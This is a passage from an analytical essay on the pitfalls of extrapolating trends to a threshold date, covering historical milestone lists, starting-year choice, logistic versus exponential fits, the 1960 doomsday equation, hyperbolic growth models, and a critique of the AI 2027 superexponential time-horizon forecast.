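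Another weakness of his scheme is that most years offer some event that could be called a milestone in hindsight. A later version, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), put the next milestone around 2020, and someone looking back now could choose either language models or the pandemic to fit that date.

Modis had raised the same objection to his own work in 2012, when someone told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and he doubted that anyone would think so in a thousand years. In 2025 he replied that people do not forget the most important events, and that there has been little time to forget them since the Renaissance. This is somewhat convincing for the printing press. But the most recent milestone on his 2025 list is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", and social media includes Facebook, whose lasting importance he had doubted in 2012.

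The acceleration may still be real despite this objection, since the power that Adams tried to measure did grow enormously in the nineteenth century. Memory alone would also put the date at about 2000, when Modis and Panov were compiling their lists, rather than at 2027 or 2029. But dates calculated from single gaps on Modis's list range from 2000 to 2089, so they cannot rule out 2000. List-makers may also hesitate to include very recent events, which would lengthen the last gap and push the date later.

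### Are the lists independent?

Korotayev seriously doubted such lists until he found that two of them agreed. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other's project. Korotayev compared their references and found no source in common. Modis had used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists and in Russian. One list has 27 milestones and the other has 20, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both.

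This is good evidence that neither man copied the other, but it does not answer the objection about memory, because both were looking back from almost the same year. If people remember events in proportion to how recent they are, two strangers who make lists at the same time will get nearly the same date. If anything, the objection is stronger because the lists agree on the date but share so few events. This suggests that the shape of the curve comes from how people make lists and not from the particular events. Schmidhuber had noticed the same problem with Kurzweil's historians, who were all contemporaries.

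Modis's newer data are no more independent in this sense. He pooled 128 events, mostly from four lists. He got one of these lists from ChatGPT, then checked and edited it. ChatGPT was trained on existing writing, so the events it listed presumably reflect the choices of earlier authors.

The agreement also depends on using Korotayev's method for both lists. Panov's own calculation from his list gave 2004. In that calculation, the time remaining shrinks by a factor of 2.67 from one milestone to the next (Korotayev, 2017, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*). In 2001, another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, published a date of 1981. Korotayev takes the date, 2027 or 2029, as a sign that the acceleration is ending, and does not expect infinitely fast change then.

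A proper test would compare lists from different centuries. Adams's essay comes closest to that here, and the main date it gives is twelve years after he wrote it. He used a different rule, so this only weakly supports the objection, but it does not support the idea that all such lists point to the 2020s.

### Where to start an ordinary series

Forecasters who use measurements, such as the price of computing, mostly avoid the problem of memory, but they still have to choose the year their data starts. Modis's work on world population shows how much that choice can matter. In *The Singularity Myth*, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the twentieth century and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. In his 2012 chapter, he fitted the same type of curve to data from the time of Christ to 2000 and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. He put the uncertainty on that figure at up to 75% either way, but even the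 low end is far above 9 billion. The longer window covered much more history, but it had one data point every fifty years, which hid the recent slowdown in growth.

A long window can also hide a speed-up. Moravec described the computing power available to individual AI programs as flat from 1960 to 1990 and then doubling every year. A forecaster in 2000 who averaged over the full forty years would have found about ten doublings, or one every four years, and expected a thousandfold increase to take 40 years. Starting from 1990, the forecaster would have expected it to take 10. Moravec could explain this change in slope by the change in research budgets. Without an explanation, a break is suspect, because anyone who tries enough starting years on a noisy series will find one where the slope seems to change.

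The forecaster also has to decide whether to fit the trend to every system or only to those that set a record when they appeared. Records make sense if the event needs just one machine, and the full set makes more sense if the event depends on what most people own. But record performance can rise faster than typical performance simply because developers release more systems.

Suppose the typical system doubles in performance every two years, and individual systems scatter around this trend by half a doubling. Developers release one system a year at first and ten a year a decade later. The best of those ten will, on average, be about 0.8 doublings above the trend. The leading systems then appear to have made 5.8 doublings in ten years instead of 5, which shortens the apparent doubling time from 2 years to 1.7. If the scatter is measurement error, the extra progress is not real. If it reflects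 real differences between systems, the extra progress is real but will last only as long as the number of releases keeps growing.

### Long windows and short ones

A short window describes current conditions better, but it has fewer measurements to average out the noise. With n yearly measurements that scatter around a straight line by σ doublings, the typical error in the slope is about

σ × √12 / n^(3/2).

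Halving the window makes the error in the fitted slope about 2.8 times as large. If the true doubling time is 2 years and the scatter is half a doubling, a fit to 20 years of data will usually give a doubling time between 1.9 and 2.2 years. The range widens to 1.6 to 2.6 years with 10 years of data, and to 1.2 to 5.4 with 5. These ranges assume that the slope has been constant. If it has changed, fitting a longer window can give a precise estimate of a trend that no longer holds.

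A small invented series shows both problems. A quantity measured every four years from 2000 to 2024 has the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 512. The threshold is 524,288, ten doublings above the last value. The table gives the results of fitting a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of the values from four starting years. The last column repeats the calculation with a final value of 128, in case the measurement of 512 was four times too high.

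| First year used | Measurements | Doubling time | Crossing date | Crossing date if the last value is 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7 | 2.9 years | 2056 | 2065 |
| 2008 | 5 | 2.4 years | 2049 | 2061 |
| 2012 | 4 | 2.0 years | 2045 | 2058 |
| 2016 | 3 | 1.6 years | 2040 | 2056 |

Moving the start from 2000 to 2016 brings the crossing date forward by 16 years. Part of the difference comes from the longest fit passing well below the last measurement. A forecaster could correct for this by starting each extension from the last measurement and using only the slope of the fit. The dates would then be 2053 and 2040, still 13 years apart.

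The last column shows that the short window is riskier, because correcting a single measurement moves its date by 15 years, compared with 9 for the long one. To tell whether the jump at the end is a new trend or a mistake, the forecaster needs information beyond the seven numbers, such as a second measurement of the same system or a known change in how people build the machines.

Forecasters can also too easily pick the starting year that gives the date they already expected. They can guard against this by choosing the year for a stated reason before calculating the crossing date, then publishing the dates for other reasonable starting years. This matters most for short data series such as the time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete), where starting the fit a few years later noticeably shortens the doubling time.

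## Telling steady exponential growth from growth that levels off

After choosing the data and the starting year, the forecaster has to decide what kind of curve to fit. No real quantity can keep doubling at a steady rate forever, and one that is about to level off can look just like one with decades of growth left.

### How a ceiling stays hidden

The usual model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve:

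y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − tm))).

K is the ceiling, tm is the date when the quantity reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the speed of the early growth. Growth at any moment is proportional both to the amount there already is and to the share of the ceiling still unfilled. It therefore starts slowly, peaks at tm and dies away. Long before tm, the curve is almost the same as the exponential

E = K × e^(r(t − tm)),

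which doubles every ln 2 / r years. Dividing one by the other gives y/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − tm))), so as a fraction of the exponential the shortfall is

(E − y)/E = y/K.

A quantity at 5% of its ceiling is 5% below its matching exponential, and a quantity at 30% of its ceiling is 30% below.

If individual measurements scatter by about 30%, a smaller shortfall from the exponential looks like noise, so the bend stands out only once the quantity has passed 30% of its ceiling. By then it can grow at most another 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings. Cutting the noise to 10% would reveal the bend about two doubling times sooner, with 3.3 doublings left. Averaging many measurements also helps. But the forecaster has to fit the exponential to the same data, and the bend lowers the fitted growth rate, which hides part of the shortfall.

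Modis thought most people could tell the curves apart once the exponential was 15% above the logistic, which happens when the logistic reaches 13% of its ceiling. It took longer in his own example, cumulative US oil production. An exponential fitted the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did, and by 1951 the total had reached about 20% of the fitted ceiling.

### Different ceilings, same early data

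The matching exponential can also be written as K e^(−r tm) × e^(rt). Early data determine r and the product K e^(−r tm), but not the ceiling K and the midpoint tm separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves both the product and the early curve unchanged.

The table shows an invented quantity that starts at about 1 and at first doubles every two years, with three possible ceilings.

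| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.98 | 3.85 |
| 8 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 12 | 64 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 39.0 |
| 16 | 256 | 256 | 204 | 71.9 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 | 91.1 |

In year 8, the curve with a ceiling of 100 is only 14% below the exponential. The curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 differ by less than 2%, even though the second ceiling is a thousand times higher.

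For a forecast date, what matters is whether the ceiling is above the threshold C. Setting y equal to C and solving for the date shows that the logistic crosses later than the exponential by

D × log2(K / (K − C)),

where D is the early doubling time. If the ceiling is ten times the threshold, the delay is about a seventh of a doubling time. If it is twice the threshold, the delay is one doubling time, and if it is only 10% higher, three and a half. If the ceiling is at or below the threshold, the crossing never happens. So the usual outcome is either a date close to the exponential one or no date at all, and early data cannot show which.

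### Thirty-five thousand simulated forecasts

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how accurately a forecaster can estimate the ceiling of an S-curve. They generated artificial data series from known S-curves, added random errors and fitted a logistic curve to each, about 35,000 fits in all. They varied the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data covered. When the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling was within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

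This is less useful than it sounds, because a quantity at half its ceiling has only one doubling left. The uncertainty grows quickly when the data cover less of the curve. Modis's ceiling of 1.75 trillion people came from data covering 23% of the fitted curve, and he took his 75% margin of error from these simulations. Even with that margin, the highest ceiling is seven times the lowest.

The simulations are also a best case, since every artificial history was logistic. Forecasters often use another S-shaped curve, the Gompertz. Franses (1994), in *A Method to Select Between Gompertz and Logistic Trend Curves*, notes that the two can look alike in some phases, although only the logistic is symmetric. Gompertz growth is fastest at 37% of the ceiling, and logistic growth at 50%. If growth was fastest when the level was 100, the ceiling is 200 on a logistic curve and about 270 on a Gompertz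 curve.

Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, he fitted each series several times with different weights on the points and kept the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

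In his 1992 book *Prediction*, excerpted in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), Modis argues that the theory of natural growth is fundamental and that any deviation must come from how the forecaster used the theory. A forecaster who reasons this way can never learn from a failed forecast that the quantity was not following a logistic curve.

### The peak of an epidemic

Epidemics should be easier to forecast than technologies, because epidemiologists understand the mechanism and new data arrive every day. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) took a standard epidemic model, added movement in and out of confinement, and fitted it to Spain's daily Covid counts for 1 to 29 March 2020. They kept the whole range of infection, recovery and confinement rates that agreed with the data, rather than only the best-fitting ones.

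The model matched the past well, but its forecasts disagreed. In 26% of them, the lockdown then in force brought the epidemic to a peak, and in the other 74% it only slowed the growth. The real peak came around 18 April, but that does not prove the 74% wrong, because Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, by closing non-essential businesses.

Castro and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the way confinement changes growth. Confinement moves the epidemic from one exponential rate to another, which may be negative, so that cases fall, or positive but lower, so that they rise more slowly. In both cases the curve bends downward during the transition. A bend in a technology trend may likewise lead to a ceiling or to a slower exponential. When Moore changed his doubling time from one year to two, for example, growth had slowed but was far from over.

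Better data would not have solved the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, *Predictability* (2020), Castro and colleagues simulated an epidemic that the lockdown would fail to control and fitted the model to complete, error-free data from its growing phase. The fit still produced a wide range of possible futures, including a 3% chance that the lockdown would work. Adding more data did not always narrow the range. This may be partly because the fitting method still allowed for measurement errors of unknown size, so it could not rule out slightly different growth rates, and small differences in growth rate compound over time.

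Other outbreaks show the same pattern. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. For SARS in Toronto in 2003, *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that its method could detect turning points five to ten days after they happened. At least one forecast did predict a turning point, but only three days ahead. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast, finished on 10 April 2022, that correctly predicted a turning point on 13 April.

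### The case for a ceiling, and stacked S-curves

Nobody in this debate thinks that a quantity can grow exponentially forever. Modis argues that anything that multiplies within a limited space will follow an S-curve, such as rabbits in a fenced field or a new product in its market. One of his best examples is a curve he fitted to the share of American deaths caused by AIDS, using data up to 1988, when many forecasters expected catastrophe. The curve levelled off at 2.3% in the late 1990s, and later data followed it closely until better treatment brought deaths down.

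Computing has physical limits too. The writer Charles Stross, quoted by Frase (2011) in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, pointed out that a chip cannot have more components than it has atoms. Economic limits can come much sooner. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander describes how the air-speed record rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Going faster was not worth the money and regulatory trouble.

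The standard reply is that a new technology can take over when an old one reaches its limit. Stross himself thought that a series of overlapping S-curves might look like one continuous acceleration. If each technology improves performance tenfold and a new one takes over every ten years, performance doubles about every three years on average, even though each technology levels off. The long trend then depends on new technologies arriving on time and bringing improvements as large as before.

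Forecasters can include a succession of growth phases in one curve, as Meyer (1994) does in *Bi-logistic growth* with two logistic phases that may overlap or follow one another. Adding the second phase means estimating another ceiling, midpoint and growth rate. This helps to describe a second phase that has already begun, but data from the first phase contain no information about the size of the second.

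Kurzweil relies on such successions of S-curves, but Modis argues that the series must itself follow a larger S-curve. In his model, individual technologies last longest near the middle of the larger curve. If product generations get shorter after a long one, he takes this as a sign that the whole field is nearing its limit. When products change three times as often as they used to, he estimates that the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted.

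Kurzweil and Modis can both cite shortening product generations as evidence, Kurzweil for acceleration and Modis for growth that levels off. In Modis's model, the improvements shrink along with the lifetimes, whereas in an acceleration each short generation still brings as large a gain as the long ones did. A forecaster should therefore measure the gains as well as the time between products.

A successor should also be visible before the old technology stalls. Modis calculates that the transition is smooth when the new technology is about 3% of the way up its curve and the old one is about 90% of the way up its own.

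### The speed curve that reached orbit

In 1961 the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, described a chart of the fastest speeds people had reached. It started with walking at 4 mph, then horses at 30 mph, a train at 128 mph in 1905 and aircraft at twice the speed of sound in 1952. Stine noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle had levelled off, while the combined curve became steeper. The curve bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, which means the top speed grew faster than exponentially.

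According to Stine, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the curve in 1953 to convince people that space flight was coming. He wrote that they used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, and Sputnik did so that October. The story depends on his word. He worked closely with a former head of that office, so he was well placed to know, but he wrote after Sputnik and cited no document from 1953. His article is an excerpt from a longer essay, "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", which Sullivan's mailing-list post *PREDICTION* (1996) dates to May 1961.

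Stine then extended the curve and predicted that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by 1982. He admitted that he had no idea how, but concluded that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming within the next few years because the curve required it. This reasoning is backwards, since the curve could keep rising only if somebody found a successor to the rocket, and he had no candidate. His energy curve also implied that a single person would control the output of the sun by 1981.

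Between 1952 and Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, the record for crewed speed rose from about 1,300 mph to about 17,500 mph, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Since then it has risen by about 40%. The Artemis II crew returned from their trip around the Moon in 2026 at nearly 25,000 mph, as Space Daily reports in *The Artemis II rocket and spacecraft took nearly 12 hours to crawl* (2026), which is about the same speed at which the Apollo crews returned in the late 1960s.

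People already knew in 1961 that infinite speed was impossible, but the curve leveled off at about 25,000 mph, nearly 15 doublings below the speed of light. People stopped going faster because a return trip to the Moon needs about that speed and no government has paid for a crewed mission that needs more. A known physical limit is therefore only an upper bound on where a trend will level off.

### Ceilings announced too early

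Forecasters who expected a slowdown were also wrong about space flight. The introduction to Stine's article lists several forecasts from just after Sputnik. The planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed rocket by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion at the start of 1958 and predicted that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980. Gagarin reached orbit in April 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. By then the steep curve had given better forecasts for more than a decade, but it soon became useless for predicting further progress.

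Official forecasts of solar power made this mistake repeatedly. Alexander discusses a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual installations with the forecasts in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. The forecasts showed yearly installations levelling off or even falling a little, but installations kept growing at the same rate. Such an error compounds. If yearly installations double every three years, a forecast that holds them constant will be too low by a factor of two after three years and four after six.

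Starting each forecast from the latest figure corrects the level but leaves the slope wrong. The United Nations made this error for countries with falling birth rates. It kept projecting that the decline would slow, but birth rates kept falling at the old pace. A birth rate cannot fall below zero, so the decline has to slow eventually. It may have done so recently in South Korea, but birth rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling when Alexander wrote.

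Alexander picked these examples for his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". He gave first place to a logistic curve that a Wharton team fitted to AI data in early 2026. The examples show that experts can announce a ceiling too early many times in a row, but because he picked them for being wrong, they can't show how often this happens compared with the opposite mistake.

Modis provides two more examples. In 2012 he expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of the population to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. He allowed for another wave of growth after a lull, but well over half of that population is now online. He also argued that none of the trends behind Kurzweil's Singularity had more than about a fourteenfold increase left. At 31.3% a year, Del Sozzo and colleagues' slower estimate for Nvidia's chips, performance per dollar would have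 grown about 34-fold from 2012 to 2025.

He reasoned that a trend seriously affects society only after it passes about a tenth of its ceiling. This was roughly true in his examples. But a forecaster learns the ceiling only after growth has stopped, and computing could change society a great deal at a thousandth of what is physically possible.

### "As long again"

Alexander suggests that a forecaster who does not understand what drives a trend should assume it will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives a 22% chance that it will end within two more years.

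The calculation assumes that the forecaster comes across the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that is already over, u, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted a years has a total life of a/u years. It ends within the next x years if a/u is less than a + x, or in other words if u is greater than a/(a + x). The probability of that is

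1 − a/(a + x).

With a = 7 and x = 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance that it ends within seven years is 50%, so seven years is the median. Alexander also calls this the average, but a Pareto distribution like this one has no finite average because very long lives are too likely. The trend has a 25% chance of lasting more than 21 further years and a 10% chance of lasting more than 63.

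Alexander's rule gives the chance that a trend lasts until its crossing date. If the trend is a years old and the threshold is w years away, that chance is a/(a + w). For a threshold 15 years away, a seven-year-old trend has a 32% chance of getting there unchanged and a sixty-year-old trend has an 80% chance. By this rule, a forecaster who extends a short trend a long way should expect it to change before it reaches the threshold. But the rule is about how long a trend keeps its shape, so some of those changes would be accelerations, and the 22% is not the chance of a slowdown.

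The two-year figure depends on when the forecaster thinks the trend began. Alexander says AI has been improving dramatically since at least GPT-1, which he dates to 2017. Starting there lowers the figure to 18%, while a forecaster who thinks the current pace began only two years ago gets 50%.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people rarely study a trend until it has become impressive. If nobody pays attention during the first half of a trend's life, u lies between one half and 1, the chance of an end within two years doubles to 44%, and the trend can last at most seven more years. But a trend can also attract attention early because investors or researchers are looking for the next big thing, which removes or even reverses the bias.

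Alexander uses the rule to argue that people who say AI will level off before it becomes dangerous should either describe the mechanism or accept the default. That is fair, but the default also gives an even chance that the trend will change within seven years, so anyone who extends the trend beyond that should also explain why.

He recommends the rule only when the forecaster knows nothing better, and usually the forecaster knows something. In 1961, crewed speeds had been rising rapidly for 58 years, since the first aeroplane. The rule would have given a 12% chance that the rise would end within eight years, as it did. A forecaster could have predicted the end by asking which crewed missions anyone planned to pay for and how fast they had to go.

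## Curves that reach infinity at a finite date

A quantity on a logistic curve takes longer and longer to double. Other quantities have doubled faster each time, sometimes for centuries. A curve that keeps doubling faster can become infinite at a finite date, which an exponential never does. Mathematicians call the point where this happens a pole, so the date is the curve's pole date.

### Why the doublings shrink

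An exponential has a constant percentage growth rate. Suppose instead that the rate rises in proportion to the quantity N, so that twice as many people also grow twice as fast in percentage terms. If c is a constant, the growth rate is cN and the increase per year is

dN/dt = cN × N = cN².

This is easiest to solve by following 1/N, which falls at the constant speed c. Anything that falls at a constant speed reaches zero, and when 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. Starting from the level N0 at time t0, that happens at

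t* = t0 + 1/(cN0), and until then N = 1/(c(t* − t)).

This is the hyperbolic curve, and Korotayev's formula for historical milestones has the same shape. Because cN0 is the current growth rate, the time until the pole date is one divided by that rate, or 50 years at 2% a year. The quantity doubles in the first 25 years and is then growing at 4% a year, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 50 years.

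Much weaker feedback can still make a curve reach infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate of a quantity N is proportional to N^s, each doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long as the last, and the time left until infinity is 1/(s × current growth rate). With s = 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and a quantity now growing at 2% a year reaches infinity in 100 years. With s = 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long, and reaching infinity takes 500 years. The finite date disappears only at s = 0, which is ordinary exponential growth. The date therefore depends on how fast the doubling time is shrinking, which is harder to measure than the doubling time itself.

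The choice of threshold, however, hardly affects the predicted date. With s = 1 and 50 years to go, the quantity reaches a thousand times its present level 18 days before the pole date, and a million times that level 26 minutes before. If it instead grew exponentially at 2% a year, it would reach those two thresholds about 350 years apart.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, calculated that the human population would become infinite in late 2026. Their title gave the day as Friday, 13 November, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday.

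Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, and this assumption leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot communicate compete with one another for food, but people form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better technology and faster growth. They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), which gives

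N = K / (t* − t)^k.

To find the three constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another source. The best fit had

- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009.

Since k is very close to 1, the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. On the curve, the population doubles in (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the years left, or just over half of them. The doubling time is 34 years from 1960, 19 from 1990 and three and a half from 2020.

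They also claimed, without printing the calculations, that their equation would have worked centuries earlier. With the evidence available in their own day, they said, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are large compared with the time that remained until 2026, about a quarter of it for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and an eighth for Napoleon. Because 2026 was still in the future, the retrospective predictions could show only that earlier data agreed with the 1960 fit, not that the date was right.

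They also argued that they were extending the data by only 4%, about 70 years beyond a record of nearly 2,000 years, but in their formula the population doubles infinitely many times in those 70 years. The early data were also less reliable than the small error on k suggests. The formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, and most later estimates are two to three times that.

The authors knew that the population could not become infinite. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They used the result to argue for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to reduce the average family to a little over two children. They listed laws and heavy taxes on larger families among the measures under discussion.

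### When the population left the curve

The table compares their formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population. The growth rates are yearly averages over the following ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
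| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

For more than thirty years the formula's predictions were too low. In 1980 there were about 12% more people than it predicted, and the actual population did not fall below the curve until around 1995. But the actual growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and by the 1980s it was clearly lower than the formula required. Checking whether the doubling time was still shrinking would have revealed the failure about fifteen years earlier than checking only the total population.

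The growth rate fell because the average number of children per woman dropped from about five in the 1960s to between two and two and a half now. That is close to what the peoplo-stat was supposed to achieve. China used coercion, but in most countries family size fell as fewer children died, more girls went to school and contraception spread. The 1960 argument depended on better technology continuing to produce more people. That feedback stopped once people used their wealth to have smaller families, long before food or space ran short.

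The pole date, 13 November 2026, passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. In 2025 the physicist Victor Yakovenko had refitted the curve, which moved the pole date to 2030 and turned the pole into a peak. The mathematical change is small, since a hyperbolic curve stays finite if something keeps its denominator from reaching zero. But the world still adds about 70 million people a year, so growth would have to stop very suddenly for the population to peak near 2030, and the United Nations projects growth until the 2080s. Changing the formula to allow for a slowdown that has already happened does not make the date it now gives reliable.

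### The same curve in economics

Economists have a better reason to consider hyperbolic growth than a good fit. More people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history more output led to more people. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves with a pole, a date at which they reach infinity, to world population, economic output and stock market indices. They found the data compatible with a common pole date of 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, some 80 years before that date, and took this as the start of a transition that would keep growth finite. They may be right, but this interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, because both accelerating and slowing growth count as evidence for it.

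In 2020, David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the hyperbolic growth model. In his version, a plague leaves the economy smaller and all later growth starts from there, whereas in an ordinary curve fit, the next data point is expected to be back on the curve. The model gives a range of possible dates at which output becomes infinite, and when he fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE, the median was 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and does not settle into steady growth, not as a forecast of infinite output. Recent growth is evidence against the date, because a hyperbolic curve requires the growth rate to keep rising, and world output growth fell from around 5% a year in the 1960s to around 3% in recent decades.

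In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson fitted a similarly long record with a model that does not reach infinity at a finite date. He described history as a sequence of exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode the doubling time is roughly constant, and each new mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Taken together, the modes look like a smooth hyperbola, but they lead to a different forecast. An economy growing by 3% a year goes on doubling every 23 years until a new mode begins, and a mode a hundred times faster would double it every twelve weeks. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that such a mode might appear within a century, a forecast based on only two transitions.

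In a study first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that an acceleration was under way. If computers can replace other inputs to production well enough to make growth explode, early signs should appear in ordinary statistics, such as rising productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Most of his tests were negative. Where a trend did run in the predicted direction, it would have taken about a century to reach the necessary level. The tests use data from before modern language models, so they provide little evidence about the present decade. But they test the mechanism directly, which fitting a curve to total output cannot do.

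### When the best pole date is never

A computer can fit a hyperbolic curve to almost anything, and the fit will come with a date. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, made a joke of this, complete with a countdown in milliseconds, but the analysis behind the joke is useful. It takes five measures of AI progress, including test scores, the price of using a model and the time between major releases. Each gets its own curve of the form

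y = k / (t* − t) + c,

and all five share one pole date, t*. When Pedersen chose the t* that minimized the total error, the answer was always the latest date the program was allowed to try. Allowing later dates just moved the answer later.

A hyperbola looks almost straight when its pole is far away. If the data lie close to a straight line, each postponement of the pole therefore improves the fit a little, and the best fit puts the pole at infinity. A program that searches only as far as 2050 will return 2050, and the forecaster may mistake this search limit for a finding.

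Pedersen then fitted each series separately and kept only those whose best-fitting curve reached infinity at a finite date. Only one qualified, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, and its curve reaches infinity on a Tuesday in 2034. A straight line fitted the other four measures better. When a reader found mistakes in three of the test scores, Pedersen corrected them, but the date did not change, because the scores had no influence on it.

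Keeping only the series with a finite pole guarantees a finite date, so the 2034 result is not evidence that anything will happen then. A fashionable word can spread through the research literature at an accelerating rate for a few years even if the machines don't change. Before reporting a pole date, a forecaster should move it decades later and see whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

### Ten first doublings to infinity

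The most influential recent use of such a curve was in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. One of its supporting forecasts estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply. It started from AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. The forecasters gave about 40% probability each to exponential growth and to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

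If the first doubling takes a time D and each one takes a fraction q of the time before it, the total for all the doublings there could ever be is

D + Dq + Dq² + … = D / (1 − q).

With q = 0.9 this is 10D, so infinity is always ten first doublings away. The forecast's central estimate for D was 4.5 months, which puts the pole 45 months after the start. The first n doublings take

D × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q).

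The curve belongs to the same family as the 1960 doomsday equation, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last and s = 1. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, s = 0.15.

The scenario's two main forecasters disagreed widely about the threshold. Nikola Jurkovic set it at one and a half months of work, about 10 doublings from a horizon of 15 minutes, and Eli Lifland set it at ten years, about 16 doublings from the same start. The table lists the waits in months, before the model's other adjustments.

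| Change in each doubling time | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 | 30 |

On the exponential curve, the choice of threshold changes the date by more than two years. On the curves that reach infinity, it changes the date by eight months at 10% and four months at 15%. But the date then depends heavily on that percentage, which is hard to measure. The forecasters set it at exactly 10% and, in the original model, gave it no margin of error.

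### The critique and the reply

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked through the model's code and published a long critique in June 2025. A Reddit user tested the model by starting the simulation with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026. The shorter horizon adds about 36 doublings, but under the formula's central estimates they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months. The forecast hardly changes when the starting time horizon is 60 billion times shorter, so its date comes from the shape of the curve.

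The forecasters gave three reasons for the shape. Going from week-long to year-long tasks may require fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week, AI had improved faster in 2024 than before, and a superhuman AI might have no limit on the length of task it could handle. Titotal replied that long tasks may be harder for AI because there are fewer worked examples to learn from, and that the recent speed-up could equally be the start of a new, faster exponential. The first reason has some merit, since people who can manage a six-month project can often manage a year-long one. But it only supports shrinking doubling times in general, and 10% is one of many possible rates.

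Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the eleven available measurements, and both fit about equally well. One reached infinity before 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030.

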